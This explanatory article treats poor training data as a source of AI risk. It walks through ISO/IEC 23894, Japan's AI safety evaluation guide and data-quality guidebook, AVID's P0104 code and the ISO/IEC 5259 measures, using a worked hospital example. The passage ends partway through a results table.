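# Poor training data quality as a source of AI risk in standards and taxonomies

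## What is poor training data, and what makes it a source of risk?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. They are poor when they are incomplete, wrongly labelled, biased or unlike the conditions in which the system will operate. Poor training data can make a system unreliable or unsafe, so several standards and taxonomies include data quality in their accounts of AI risk. Two of these are international standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. ISO/IEC 23894 is a guide to risk management for organisations that build or use AI, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series supplies measures of data quality. The Japan AI Safety Institute's "Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety" also covers data quality, as does entry P0104 in the taxonomy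 of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures.

### How a model learns

Machine learning uses training on data in place of the rules that programmers write for conventional software. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on what the data contain, as the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards, explains in its entry on ISO/IEC 5259-3.

A hospital might want to predict which patients will fall seriously ill again within a month of going home. Its records hold one row per past patient. Each row has features, which are recorded properties such as age, diagnosis and number of earlier admissions, and a label, which is the answer the model is trained to predict, in this case whether the patient fell ill again. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces a prediction for each row. A "loss" function measures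 the mismatch between the prediction and the label. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss. The developers then check the model on test data, which are separate examples not used in training.

With n examples, the quantity that training drives down is

(1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for example i, label of example i)

and most of the trouble with poor data is already visible in it. The label stands in for the truth, whether or not it is true. Each example has a weight of 1/n, so a group that makes up 2% of the rows contributes 2% of the terms, and a large error on that group barely moves the average. A kind of patient with no rows contributes nothing.

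Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained on plain text, which needs no human labels. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the label is the token that actually comes next. After "the kidneys filter the", the label might be "blood". Because the labels come from the text itself, a false sentence works like a wrong label. Training on a web page that gives the wrong dose of a drug shifts the model's parameters towards predicting that dose, in the same way that it would for a correct dose. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller sets of examples that people or other models have written or rated.

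### Four defects, and data poisoning

- Missing data are values or whole examples absent from the dataset. Staff on a busy night shift skip the blood-pressure field, and the records have gaps for emergency patients.
- Mislabelled data carry the wrong answer. A radiologist marks a scan with a small tumour as clear.
- Biased data lean systematically in one direction. The hospital counts patients as ill again only if they return to the same hospital, so those who live far away and go elsewhere appear healthy.
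- Unrepresentative data have the wrong mix of examples for the population or conditions of use. The hospital trains its model on patients from a wealthy suburb and then uses it in an inner-city clinic.

These categories overlap. Many writers also use "bias" for an unrepresentative mix of records, but here it has the narrower meaning that the recorded values themselves are skewed. A dataset can be unrepresentative even if every record is accurate, which is one reason why checking records one at a time is not enough. Missing values can also make a dataset unrepresentative. If the missing blood pressures belong mostly to emergency patients, and the developers drop incomplete rows, emergency patients become scarce in the data.

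Data poisoning, unlike accidental error, is deliberate tampering with training data. A single wrong label looks the same whether a tired annotator or an attacker put it there, so it may be impossible to tell which happened from the dataset alone. The two need different remedies because an attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage and evade the usual checks. Better form-filling does little to prevent this. Restricting who can change the data and recording where the data came from helps more. The AI Standards Hub's entry on ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists biased training data and data poisoning as separate data-quality challenges.

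### How poor data can cause a fault and hide it

Suppose that the hospital's records include few patients from a minority group, and that a model trained on those records is wrong for 5% of majority patients and 25% of minority patients (the figures in this example are invented). The hospital draws its test data from the same records, so only 2% of the test cases come from the minority, and the overall error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 25% = 5.4%. When the hospital uses the same model at a clinic where 20% of patients belong to the minority, the error rate rises to 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%.

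| Per 1,000 patients | Majority: cases | Majority: errors | Minority: cases | Minority: errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 980 | 49 | 20 | 5 | 5.4% |
| Clinic | 800 | 40 | 200 | 50 | 9.0% |

The fault arose because the training data included too few minority patients, and it went unnoticed because the test data also included too few. If the hospital adds minority cases only to the test data, it will find the fault but not fix it. If it adds them only to the training data, the model may improve, but nobody can tell by how much.

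Reporting the error rate for each group separately helps, but the estimate for a small group is imprecise. With 20 minority cases and a true error rate of 25%, the expected number of errors is five, but the count would vary by chance between two and nine in about 96% of such test sets. The hospital could therefore measure an error rate anywhere from 10% to 45%. Near 10%, the gap between the groups would look modest, and only a larger sample of minority patients would correct that impression.

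### The example in the terms of ISO 31000

Most of the vocabulary for discussing poor training data as a risk comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), which covers every kind of risk in every sector. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from what someone expected. A risk source is an element that, alone or in combination with others, can give rise to risk. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects objectives, and likelihood is the chance of something happening, whether people measure it or judge it.

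In the hospital example, the risk source is the scarcity of minority patients in the training data. The move to the new clinic is an event, and so is each wrong prediction there. The consequence is that a patient goes home without the follow-up they needed, and the hospital falls short of its aim of preventing relapses. The likelihood of a wrong prediction is 9% across the clinic and 25% for a minority patient, but the hospital believes it is 5.4%. The words "in combination" matter in the definition of a risk source because the overall error rate rises only when a model trained on the skewed records is used on a different population, although the rate for minority patients is 25% in both populations.

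ISO 31000 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and adds in a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. The hospital's test was such a control, since it was run and still missed the fault. Poor data can therefore enter a risk assessment both as a risk source, in the training data, and as a weak control, in the test data.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 offers

SC 42 adapted this scheme to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). An organisation may tailor this guidance to its own circumstances. Before publication, the standard's editor stressed in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) that it contains no requirements and provides no basis for certification. Auditors can, however, certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Cloud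 Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* quotes that standard's control on data quality, under which an organisation "shall" define and document data-quality requirements and ensure that its data meet them.

ISO/IEC 23894 has three main parts, which follow the clauses of ISO 31000: principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation's work, and the process itself. Many of its headings only refer back to ISO 31000. Under the principle of inclusiveness, it notes that stakeholders can help to identify risks in the collection, source and use of data, including cases where the people described by the data are outliers. A nurse from the new clinic, for example, might have spotted at once that the hospital's records did not resemble the clinic's patients. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), reproduces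 the international text without modification. In its table on an organisation's internal context, it notes that AI systems can impose extra quality and completeness constraints on data. It gives no figure for how complete the data must be; the ISO/IEC 5259 series contains the measures.

In outline, an organisation managing a data risk would first settle the scope, the context and its criteria for judging how much risk is too much. CEN-CENELEC's text also recommends a documented inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, and particular attention to risk management in each individual AI project. The organisation would then identify the risks. Deussen lists what to look for: assets and their value to the organisation, to individuals and to society, then risk sources, potential outcomes, existing controls and consequences. The hospital would record its patients' health and its own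 reputation as assets, the thin minority records as a risk source, and the test it already runs as an existing control.

In analysis, the organisation estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are. In evaluation, it compares the result with criteria it has chosen, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. If the hospital's criterion is an overall error below 6%, the model passes at 5.4%. If the criterion is that no group should have an error above 10%, the same model fails, provided the hospital has enough minority cases to detect the higher error. A hospital using either criterion could fairly say that it had followed the guidance.

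The last step is risk treatment, for which Deussen gives seven options. The hospital could avoid the risk by not using the model at the clinic. It could remove the risk source by collecting more minority records and retraining. It could change the likelihood of a harmful mistake by having a doctor review the predictions, or change the consequences by phoning every patient after a week. It could share the risk through a contract or insurance, or make an informed decision to retain it. Finally, it could take on or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity, though this seems more natural for an investment than for a hospital ward.

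### Data quality as a goal and as a cause

Annex A of the standard covers objectives and Annex B covers risk sources. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reproduces the headings of both in *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. The eleven objectives include safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, and the availability and quality of training and test data. The seven risk sources include the level of automation, system hardware issues and "risk sources related to machine learning". The machine learning heading does not mention data, but machine learning depends on data, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 warns in its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) that poor data quality can bias models and compromise decisions.

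So data quality is both an objective in its own right and a possible source of harm. Treating good data as an objective means somebody can be responsible for it before anything goes wrong, and a shortfall counts as a problem without proof of injury. The drawback is that an organisation can meet the objective and stop there. The hospital might set a target of 98% complete records, hit it, and mark the data risk as treated while the model still errs on a quarter of minority patients. If the hospital instead lists poor data as a risk source, it has to trace the resulting events and consequences, where it can record the 25% error rate. It is probably safer to read data quality as a means to the other objectives, with each data target tied to the harm it is supposed to prevent, but that is an interpretation. ISO/IEC 23894 marks both annexes as "informative", meaning that they impose no requirements,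 so an organisation may link the two lists, use one of them or ignore both.

### Two meanings of "risk"

According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, standards define "risk" differently, which often causes confusion. In ISO 31000 and related standards, risk involves a deviation from objectives in either direction, good or bad. In some others, including safety standards, it covers only potential negative outcomes. Deussen compares ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with Guide 51, the ISO and IEC guide for writing safety standards, which defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO (2022), in its vocabulary of risk management, explains that the broader sense is used because organisations increasingly use risk management to pursue opportunities as well as to deal with threats.

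Poor data can be a risk source without being a safety risk. If bad viewing records make a film service recommend dull films and lose subscribers, the records are a risk source under ISO 31000 but not under the Guide 51 definition, because nobody is hurt. The fact that ISO/IEC 23894 includes data quality therefore does not establish that poor data endangers people. Establishing that requires showing how the defect leads to injury, as in the hospital example, where thin records lead to wrong predictions that leave patients without care.

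What counts as a risk also depends on whose objectives are considered. Deussen describes the standard as dealing with risks to the organisation, with effects on individuals, society and the environment considered as part of those. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre considers this a poor fit for the EU's AI Act, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The Centre argues that international standards have tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and that managing such risks differs fundamentally from addressing risks to people's health, safety and rights. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A hospital could judge the extra errors at its clinic tolerable for itself, but that would not make the minority patients any safer. Medical-device makers already use a harm-based alternative, the risk-management standard ISO 14971. ISO's guidance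 on applying it to machine learning lists data management and unwanted bias among the topics to which the risks can relate.

### Whether a revision is under way

As of June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects shows ISO/IEC 23894 as published and includes no project to revise it. New work on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, is going into a separate draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25568. According to ISO's summary, it will cover objectives, risk sources and treatment for such systems.

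ISO is revising ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines*, on which ISO/IEC 23894 is based. The third edition has reached the committee-draft stage and will replace the 2018 edition; ISO closed the comment period on 1 March 2026. ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition by date, and under its own rules a dated reference means that edition only. Once the new edition is published, the AI guidance's clause-by-clause references will therefore be to a superseded document until SC 42 updates them.

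## How do Japan's AI safety guide and the AVID taxonomy classify poor data?

ISO/IEC 23894 leaves each organisation to identify which data faults could lead to harm. The Japanese guide is more specific and lists questions for developers to ask about their data. AVID provides codes for classifying faults after they have been found in an AI system.

### The Japanese guide and its readers

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government initiative, published version 1.00 of its guide in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is mainly for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems, and for the executives responsible for safety at those companies. It deals mostly with systems that use large language models (LLMs), though parts of it apply more widely.

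The institute divides AI safety into six "key elements": human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. It then sets out ten evaluation perspectives, or headings under which an evaluator examines a system. Data quality is the ninth, in section 3.9.

The Japan AI Safety Institute released the latest version of its guide, version 1.20 of *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), on 7 July 2026. It is available only in Japanese on the guide's download page, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024). Version 1.20 adds a perspective called "observation and control" for AI agents, which plan and act with some independence. Seven of the ten older perspectives now explicitly cover agents, but data quality is still marked as a perspective for LLM systems. The data questions remain relevant to agents because agents, as the guide defines them, contain an LLM.

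### What section 3.9 asks

Section 3.9 of version 1.10 describes modest risks. Poor data may prevent proper training and so degrade the system's performance, and it may make the output less reliable. The section does not mention injury. It connects data quality to safety on the grounds that good data leads to systems that "can adequately assist end users". Yet the guide defines safety as avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment. Inadequate help can cause such damage, but evaluators have to work out how.

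The section covers training data, test data and the data used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. A hospital chatbot with perfect training data might still give the wrong dose because the guideline it looked up was out of date. The hospital would then need to replace the guideline rather than retrain the model.

The institute offers thirteen example questions. By subject, they fall into seven groups.

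| Subject | What the evaluator asks in version 1.10 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and corruption | Are the data accurate, free of corruption, grammatical and understandable to people? |
| Bias | Is the distribution free from biases related to race, gender, nationality, age, beliefs and other attributes? |
| Harmful content | Are the data free of offensive language, information useful for cyber-attacks or terrorism, and malicious or faulty programs? |
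| Rights and privacy | Are the data free of personal, confidential or copyrighted material that could cause legal problems? Have developers prepared them for training, for instance with privacy-enhancing technologies? |
| Provenance | Does someone manage the data's origin and versions properly? |
| Automated labelling | If software adds the labels, does it do so appropriately? |
| Sufficiency | Are the training data good enough and plentiful enough to train the system to a practical standard? |

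The sufficiency question is the only substantive change to the data quality perspective since version 1.00 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), which had the other twelve questions. Most of the 2025 revision concerned models that handle images as well as text. Several other perspectives gained questions about images, but data quality did not.

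The guide links data quality to safety, fairness and transparency but not to privacy protection or security, and the same links appear in version 1.20. This is a little odd, because the questions about personal data and malicious programs plainly concern those two areas. An evaluator who uses the table of links to find the questions on privacy would go to section 3.5, where the questions are about what the finished system reveals, and could miss the ones about what went into it.

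The questions cover the four defects in the hospital example unevenly. None of them is about missing values, and a dataset can be large enough to train on while lacking blood pressures for most emergency patients. Wrong labels presumably count as inaccurate data, but the one question about labelling concerns software, so none specifically covers a tired radiologist's mistakes. The question about bias comes closest to covering unrepresentative data, but it does not call for comparing the data with the people on whom the system will be used. The hospital could find that its records closely match the population of the suburb they came from and still be unprepared for patients at the inner-city clinic.

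The guide also sets no thresholds. A developer could answer yes to "Is the accuracy of the data maintained?" whether one label in a thousand is wrong or one in twenty. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since a film recommender can tolerate errors that a hospital cannot. But two evaluators could disagree about the same data for the same use, and section 3.9 gives no criterion for deciding between them.

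### How the guidebook fills the gaps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) gives more detailed advice. The institute wrote it with the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-funded body, and first published it in March 2025. Revisions in December 2025 and May 2026 improved the wording and layout without changing the overall content. The guidebook is not binding, and following it does not guarantee conformity with any standard.

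The guidebook looks at data quality in three ways. The "process view" follows data through eight stages, from planning to disposal, with checkpoints for each. The "governance cycle view" covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities, audits and staff. The "gateway view" covers the state of the data, using 24 quality characteristics from ISO/IEC 5259-2 and ISO/IEC 25012, a general standard on data quality. Each characteristic comes with points to check and examples of failure.

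The guidebook covers most of what section 3.9 leaves out. It lists completeness as a separate characteristic, with null values in key inputs as an example of incomplete data. Incorrect labels in training data are an example of poor accuracy, and the advice on labelling covers both manual and automated work. Its test for representativeness is whether the dataset matches the characteristics of the target population, which is the comparison the hospital needed to make.

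The guidebook also separates representativeness from balance, because real-world data are not always evenly distributed. At the clinic, 20% of patients belong to the minority. A representative dataset would have about the same share, while a balanced one would have 50%. More minority rows might well help the model learn about that group, but test data with a 50% share would no longer give the clinic's overall error rate. "Unbiased" could mean either representative or balanced, so a hospital that aims for unbiased data still has to choose between them.

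The guidebook provides a procedure for setting data quality thresholds but no numbers. An organisation should define the quality level it requires for each kind of data, set thresholds, measure the data against them, and estimate how any shortfall affects the AI system. The points to check include an error rate "within acceptable thresholds" and "minimal" missing values. The guidebook's principles include that data should be fit for purpose and that organisations should weigh quality against cost rather than pursue perfection. In high-risk uses, organisations should take particular care over issues such as provenance, representativeness and bias.

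This division of labour seems reasonable, because the institute cannot know how many errors every application can tolerate. But it means that a hospital sets its own threshold and also judges whether it has met it. Writing the threshold down before measuring would at least make it harder to adjust it to suit the result.

### The checklist and its trials

In 2025 a working group at the institute began turning the guidebook into a checklist. The checklist is a spreadsheet of more than 70 items, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Activity Report (Summary)* (2026). Each item has columns for evidence, an example of how to carry it out, an example of the risk, the person responsible and the relevant article of the EU's AI Act. Charts based on the answers show how an organisation is doing at each stage of the data lifecycle. The working group describes the checklist as a way to raise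 awareness and support practitioners, and does not expect anyone to satisfy every item.

Companies from the institute's sector groups and the National Printing Bureau tried out the checklist, with the Bureau using data from Japan's official gazette. They found that it let them check their data work comprehensively and that the items on planning gave them new ideas. But the risk examples did not adequately show why each item was necessary, and respondents could answer the same item differently. The working group is therefore considering adding maturity levels, which would record how far an organisation has got with each item. It concluded that the checklist had met its aim "to a certain extent". This feedback is about usability and does not show whether organisations that used the checklist ended up with better data or safer systems.

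In a separate experiment that measured an AI system's output, the Japan AI Safety Institute and its partners took 16 gazette documents containing amendments to laws and asked the system to identify the articles that each amendment changed. They prepared the correct answers by hand and gave the system minimal instructions. They varied the format of the documents but kept the content the same. Precision is the share of the system's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found.

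| Format of the gazette documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | 0.799 | 0.453 |
| HTML (web page), with useful and useless tags mixed together | 0.825 | 0.664 |
| HTML with all tags removed | 0.835 | 0.562 |
| Cleaned HTML with simple tags added, for example to mark articles | 0.833 | 0.643 |

The system missed more than half of the amended articles when given PDFs and about a third when given ordinary HTML. Precision hardly changed. Surprisingly, removing every tag made recall worse, presumably because some of the tags showed where one article ended and the next began. The gap between the second and fourth formats is too small to mean much with only 16 documents.

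The experiment supports the guide's decision to look beyond training data, since the system was given the gazette to read while answering. It provides little evidence about the four defects, because nobody introduced wrong labels, deleted values or changed the mix of documents. A missed amendment could matter to someone relying on the law, but the experiment did not measure such effects.

### Where AVID puts data faults

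AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit. In computer security, a vulnerability is usually a weakness that an attacker can exploit. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also counts unintentional failures as vulnerabilities, including demographic bias in a dataset and "incomplete/insufficient/poor quality datasets".

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of the taxonomy. The effect view, for auditors, sorts problems into Security, Ethics and Performance domains. The lifecycle view, for developers, has six stages, including data understanding, data preparation and deployment. A single problem has a place in both views. For example, sparse data on minority groups could be a Performance problem that arose during data preparation.

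The code P0104 belongs to the effect view. P stands for Performance, P0100 is the category "Data issues", and P0104 is the subcategory "Data quality issues". AVID's *Performance* defines it as "Missing or low-quality features in data", without saying how bad a feature has to be. It has four siblings:

- P0101, data drift, is for changes in the distribution of the input features.
- P0102, concept drift, is for changes in the distribution of the outputs or labels.
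- P0103, data entanglement, is for spurious correlations and for proxy features, which stand in for something else, as a postcode can for income.
- P0105, feedback loops, is for cases where an AI system affects the data that people later collect.

P0104 exactly describes missing blood pressures but, at least read literally, excludes missing patients, because a patient is an example rather than a feature.

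Wrong labels are harder to classify, since strictly a label is not a feature either. But the entry for P0102 uses the phrase "output feature/label", which suggests that AVID may sometimes treat a label as a kind of feature. P0102 itself doesn't fit the radiologist's error, because it covers drift and the label was wrong from the start. Most people would probably file the error under P0104 because of its name, "Data quality issues", regardless of its definition.

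Biased data could fit several AVID categories. If a feature is systematically wrong, it is a low-quality feature, so P0104 fits. If it acts as a proxy for race or income, P0103 fits better. If the main concern is that a group of people gets worse treatment, the Ethics domain fits best.

AVID has no exact match for unrepresentative data. The hospital's move to a new clinic changed the mix of patients, which resembles data drift, although "drift" suggests a gradual change in one place. P0202, which covers how well a model handles data unlike its training data, could also fit, but it is a "Model issue". The choice of code would depend on whether the person filing the report blamed the data or the model. P0104 is narrower than its name implies, so a count of P0104 records would miss many of the problems that the Japanese guide treats as poor data quality.

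Safety is a separate category in the same domain, P0400, which covers psychological, physical, socioeconomic and environmental harm. A P0104 tag therefore describes a fault in the data and does not indicate whether anyone was hurt. This separation is useful as long as people use both codes where both apply. A record of the hospital's failure could carry P0104 for missing values and P0402 (physical safety) for the patient who went without care.

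### Records and the 2026 rebuild

The public list in AVID's *Database* gives each record's title but not its taxonomy codes, so it does not show how many records are classified under P0104. The titles are only a rough guide, but none of the titles of the 39 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 mentions missing, mislabelled or low-quality data. "VirusTotal Poisoning" concerns data, but poisoning is deliberate. "Predictive Policing Biases of PredPol" might involve skewed crime records.

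In 2026, Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that the database would shift its focus to general-purpose AI, meaning generative models and the tools, applications and agents built with them. Records from before 2025 remain as legacy entries. The release added 277 reports, and the numbering for 2026 has since passed 700. For now, AVID is recording new submissions as reports of particular occurrences. It is not adding new vulnerabilities, its term for recurring failures, because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

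The taxonomy lost its central position in the same rebuild. Every record used to have a place in the Security, Ethics and Performance scheme, which is now one of several in a library. The others include MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws, and organisations can add their own. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy captures everything that can go wrong, and that security teams, policy teams and engineers need different ones. That is sensible, but it means a new record need not have a data-quality code.

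Most of the new reports reveal little about training data. Many describe ordinary software flaws in AI tools, and many others give results from programs that send test prompts to a model and record its replies. These tests can show that a model gives biased answers, but not whether the cause was a skewed dataset, a later stage of training or something else, and outsiders usually have no access to the training data of commercial models. As a result, P0104 seems likely to become rarer in the reports, even if poor data causes as many failures as before.

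### Questions before release and codes after a failure

Before release, the hospital's evaluators can count the minority patients in the training records, but they have not yet seen any failures and could easily decide that the data are good enough. After release, a doctor at the clinic who cannot see those records could report that the model is wrong for a quarter of minority patients, and would probably classify this as an accuracy or ethics problem. Only someone with access to the training data could trace the errors to the shortage of minority records.

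Japan's AI safety guide tells evaluators to repeat their checks while a system is in use, and AVID accepts records about datasets as well as models and systems. A researcher who finds bad labels in a public dataset could therefore report them to AVID before anyone trains a model on it. AVID also grades its reports by strength of evidence, while the Japanese guide's questions have no such grades. AVID's grades range from an "issue", based on a handful of examples, to a "detection", where a measurement has crossed a threshold or failed a statistical test.

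The guide and the taxonomy could make each other more useful. If enough AVID records carried reliable data codes, the institute could see which of its thirteen questions matched real failures and which rarely mattered. If developers published their answers to the questions, someone investigating a failure would have a place to start. At present, the hospital can keep its answers private, and the doctor who files a report cannot check them.

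## How do the ISO/IEC 5259 standards measure data quality?

The ISO/IEC 5259 series provides a formula for data accuracy and covers data for analytics in general as well as for machine learning. The Japanese guide includes a question for developers about whether their data are accurate, and AVID has a code for low-quality features, but neither provides a formula for accuracy.

### The six parts

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), outlines the rest of the series.

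- Part 1 (July 2024) explains the terms and concepts and gives examples.
- Part 2 (November 2024) contains the quality characteristics and measures, with guidance on reporting the results.
- Part 3 (2024) has requirements for managing data quality but, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) points out, no detailed methods or metrics.
- Part 4 (2024) covers the processes for preparing training and evaluation data. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) lists the labelling of training data within its scope.
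- Part 5 (February 2025) is a governance framework for boards and senior managers.
- Part 6, a technical report on visualising the measurements, was still a committee draft when Part 1 came out.

### The characteristics in Part 2

Under the ISO/IEC 5259 definition used in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), data quality means that data meet an organisation's requirements for a specific context.

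Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists 23 data quality characteristics. Fourteen come from ISO/IEC 25012, the general standard on data quality, and the other nine are additions.

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent (properties of the data themselves) | accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
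| System-dependent (properties that depend on the computer system holding the data) | availability, portability, recoverability |
| Both | accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| Additional | auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

ISO/IEC 25012 also has confidentiality, which presumably accounts for the 24 characteristics in the Japanese guidebook.

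Several of the additions describe a dataset as a whole. Reis and colleagues define balance as the distribution of entities or their attributes within a dataset, diversity as how much the samples differ in their features, similarity as how closely the samples resemble each other, and relevance as how well the dataset suits the problem. Improving one of these can worsen another. The hospital with few minority patients could copy those patients' rows until they made up half of the data. Balance would improve, but the dataset would contain many identical rows and no new information about minority patients. Reis and colleagues warn that such copying does not properly fix an imbalance and can make a model worse.

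### The usual formula

Most of the measures are simple fractions:

X = A/B

The measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number of items to which it applies. A score of 1 normally means that every item passes. For a few measures, typically those with names beginning "Risk of", 0 is the best score.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans for training a model to find tumours. Fifty have no label and 30 have a wrong one. Label completeness is 950/1,000 = 0.95. The wrong labels count towards this score because it measures only whether a scan has a label. To find them, the hospital has to compare the labels with the truth, for instance by asking a second radiologist to read the scans. The share of labels that are correct is 920/950, or about 0.97.

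The second score leaves the 50 unlabelled scans out of B because they have no label to check. Only 92% of all the scans have a correct label, which is lower than either score. The hospital could raise its label completeness to 1 by deleting the unlabelled scans. If radiologists had skipped those scans because they were hard to read, the remaining data would be less like the scans the model will be used on.

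A completeness score also depends on whether it counts cells or rows. Value completeness is the share of cells that are filled, and record completeness is the share of rows without gaps. If a table of 100 patients with ten features each has ten empty cells, its value completeness is 990/1,000 = 0.99 wherever the gaps are. Its record completeness is 0.99 if all ten gaps belong to one patient, and 0.90 if ten patients have one gap each.

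These scores give every item the same weight, as the average loss does in training. Label correctness would be 0.97 whether the 30 wrong labels were scattered at random or belonged to half of the 60 tumours in the dataset.

### Why few organisations use the measures

According to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026), organisations hardly use the measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and the related ISO/IEC 25024 because the standards do not explain how to obtain A and B. The paper's main example is syntactic accuracy, where A is the number of "syntactically accurate values", but the standard does not state how to decide whether a value is syntactically accurate. A hospital checking a column of diagnosis codes could accept anything in the right format, only codes on an official list, or only codes that its staff have used before, and its score would depend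 on which rule it chose. The standards also use "data item" to mean a column in some measures and a single cell in others.

Popular data-checking software mostly offers basic checks, such as for missing values, and leaves users to write the rules. The results don't correspond neatly to the characteristics in the standards. Two companies could both report an accuracy of 0.97 after measuring different things. Earlier attempts to apply ISO/IEC 25024 relied on handwritten rules, and in a project with three organisations, identifying those rules took longer than any other step.

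Jung and colleagues propose that anyone implementing a measure first specify four things: the column or table to score, the units to count, any reference values, and the condition each unit must meet. For an age check, these might be the age column, its non-empty cells, the range 0 to 120, and the requirement that each age fall within that range.

They then sort the measures into three classes by what each one needs:

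- Some need only the data. Value completeness and label completeness are in this class, since a program can count empty cells.
- Others need a reference, which can be a clean dataset or a parameter set by an expert. Syntactic accuracy is one, and so are the measures of relevance.
- The rest need human judgement, so nobody can fully automate them at present. They include most measures of understandability and the only measure of representativeness.

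The classification of representativeness makes sense because the hospital can't tell from its records who will come to the inner-city clinic, and somebody has to decide which population counts and which of its features matter. A measure in the second class, "distribution of data values", could help. It compares a column with a reference distribution, so the hospital could use the clinic's patient list as the reference and see the shortage of minority patients. But the hospital would have to think to ask for the list, and both sets of records would have to include minority status.

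Jung and colleagues turned 20 of the measures into an open-source program called dqmeasure. Seven need only the data, and thirteen also need a reference, which the program can usually learn from a clean dataset. All 20 concern accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness or timeliness, and only timeliness is among the nine characteristics added for machine learning. The program has no measures of balance, diversity, relevance or representativeness, the characteristics most likely to expose the hospital's problem. The six balance measures in Jung and colleagues' list would not help either, because they are all for images.

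### What happened when researchers planted errors

Jung and colleagues tested the program on a 1,000-row hospital dataset that researchers often use to compare data-cleaning methods. They split it into five parts, derived the measures' references from four, and inserted errors into the fifth at rates from 1% to 50%. They repeated this until each part had been the one with errors, using six kinds of error and fifteen measures. The table gives the average change in score for some of these at the 50% rate. A dash means the measure did not apply.

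| Error planted | Syntactic accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Value completeness | Semantic consistency | "Risk of data inconsistency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted values | +0.001 | −0.006 | −0.493 | 0.000 | +0.045 |
| Typing errors | −0.488 | −0.475 | 0.000 | −0.509 | +0.376 |
| Values swapped for others from the same column | −0.004 | −0.567 | 0.000 | −0.887 | +0.003 |
| Extreme values | −0.448 | −0.517 | 0.000 | – | +0.419 |
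| Wrong units | −0.416 | −0.465 | 0.000 | – | +0.099 |

With one exception, the scores either fell steadily or stayed the same as errors increased, and at least four measures reacted to each kind of error. The only measure that reacted to every kind compares how often each value occurs with how often it occurred in the clean data.

Syntactic accuracy barely changed when half of the values were swapped. In dqmeasure, this measure accepts any value that appears in the clean data, so a real diagnosis attached to the wrong patient passes. It would likewise accept the label "clear" on a scan with a tumour, because "clear" is a valid label.

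Two other measures did detect the swaps. Semantic consistency identifies dependencies between columns, such as a postcode that always goes with the same town, and then finds rows that break them. Semantic accuracy uses a large language model to check whether each value fits the rest of its row. At about 30 milliseconds per request, scoring a table of 41 million taxi trips this way would take around two weeks, while the other measures that Jung and colleagues timed on this table each took less than two minutes.

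The exception to the pattern was "Risk of data inconsistency", whose score rose as the data got worse. Jung and colleagues had reversed the "risk" measures so that a higher score should always mean better data. This measure gives the share of values that occur only once in their column. That makes sense for patient numbers, because two patients should not share one. But diagnoses normally repeat, and each typing error creates a new "unique" value that improves the score. Jung and colleagues conclude that people still need to decide which measures suit a dataset.

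### The link to a model's performance

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues used 745,380 synthetic patient records to train a model that predicts whether a patient fell. They added a mixture of realistic faults, including missing nursing assessments, miscoded fall risks, garbled diagnosis codes and ages wrong by a century. They measured the model's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who fell above one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

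| Share of erroneous cells | Model performance | Age within valid range | Value completeness | Syntactic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.559 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.535 | 0.995 |
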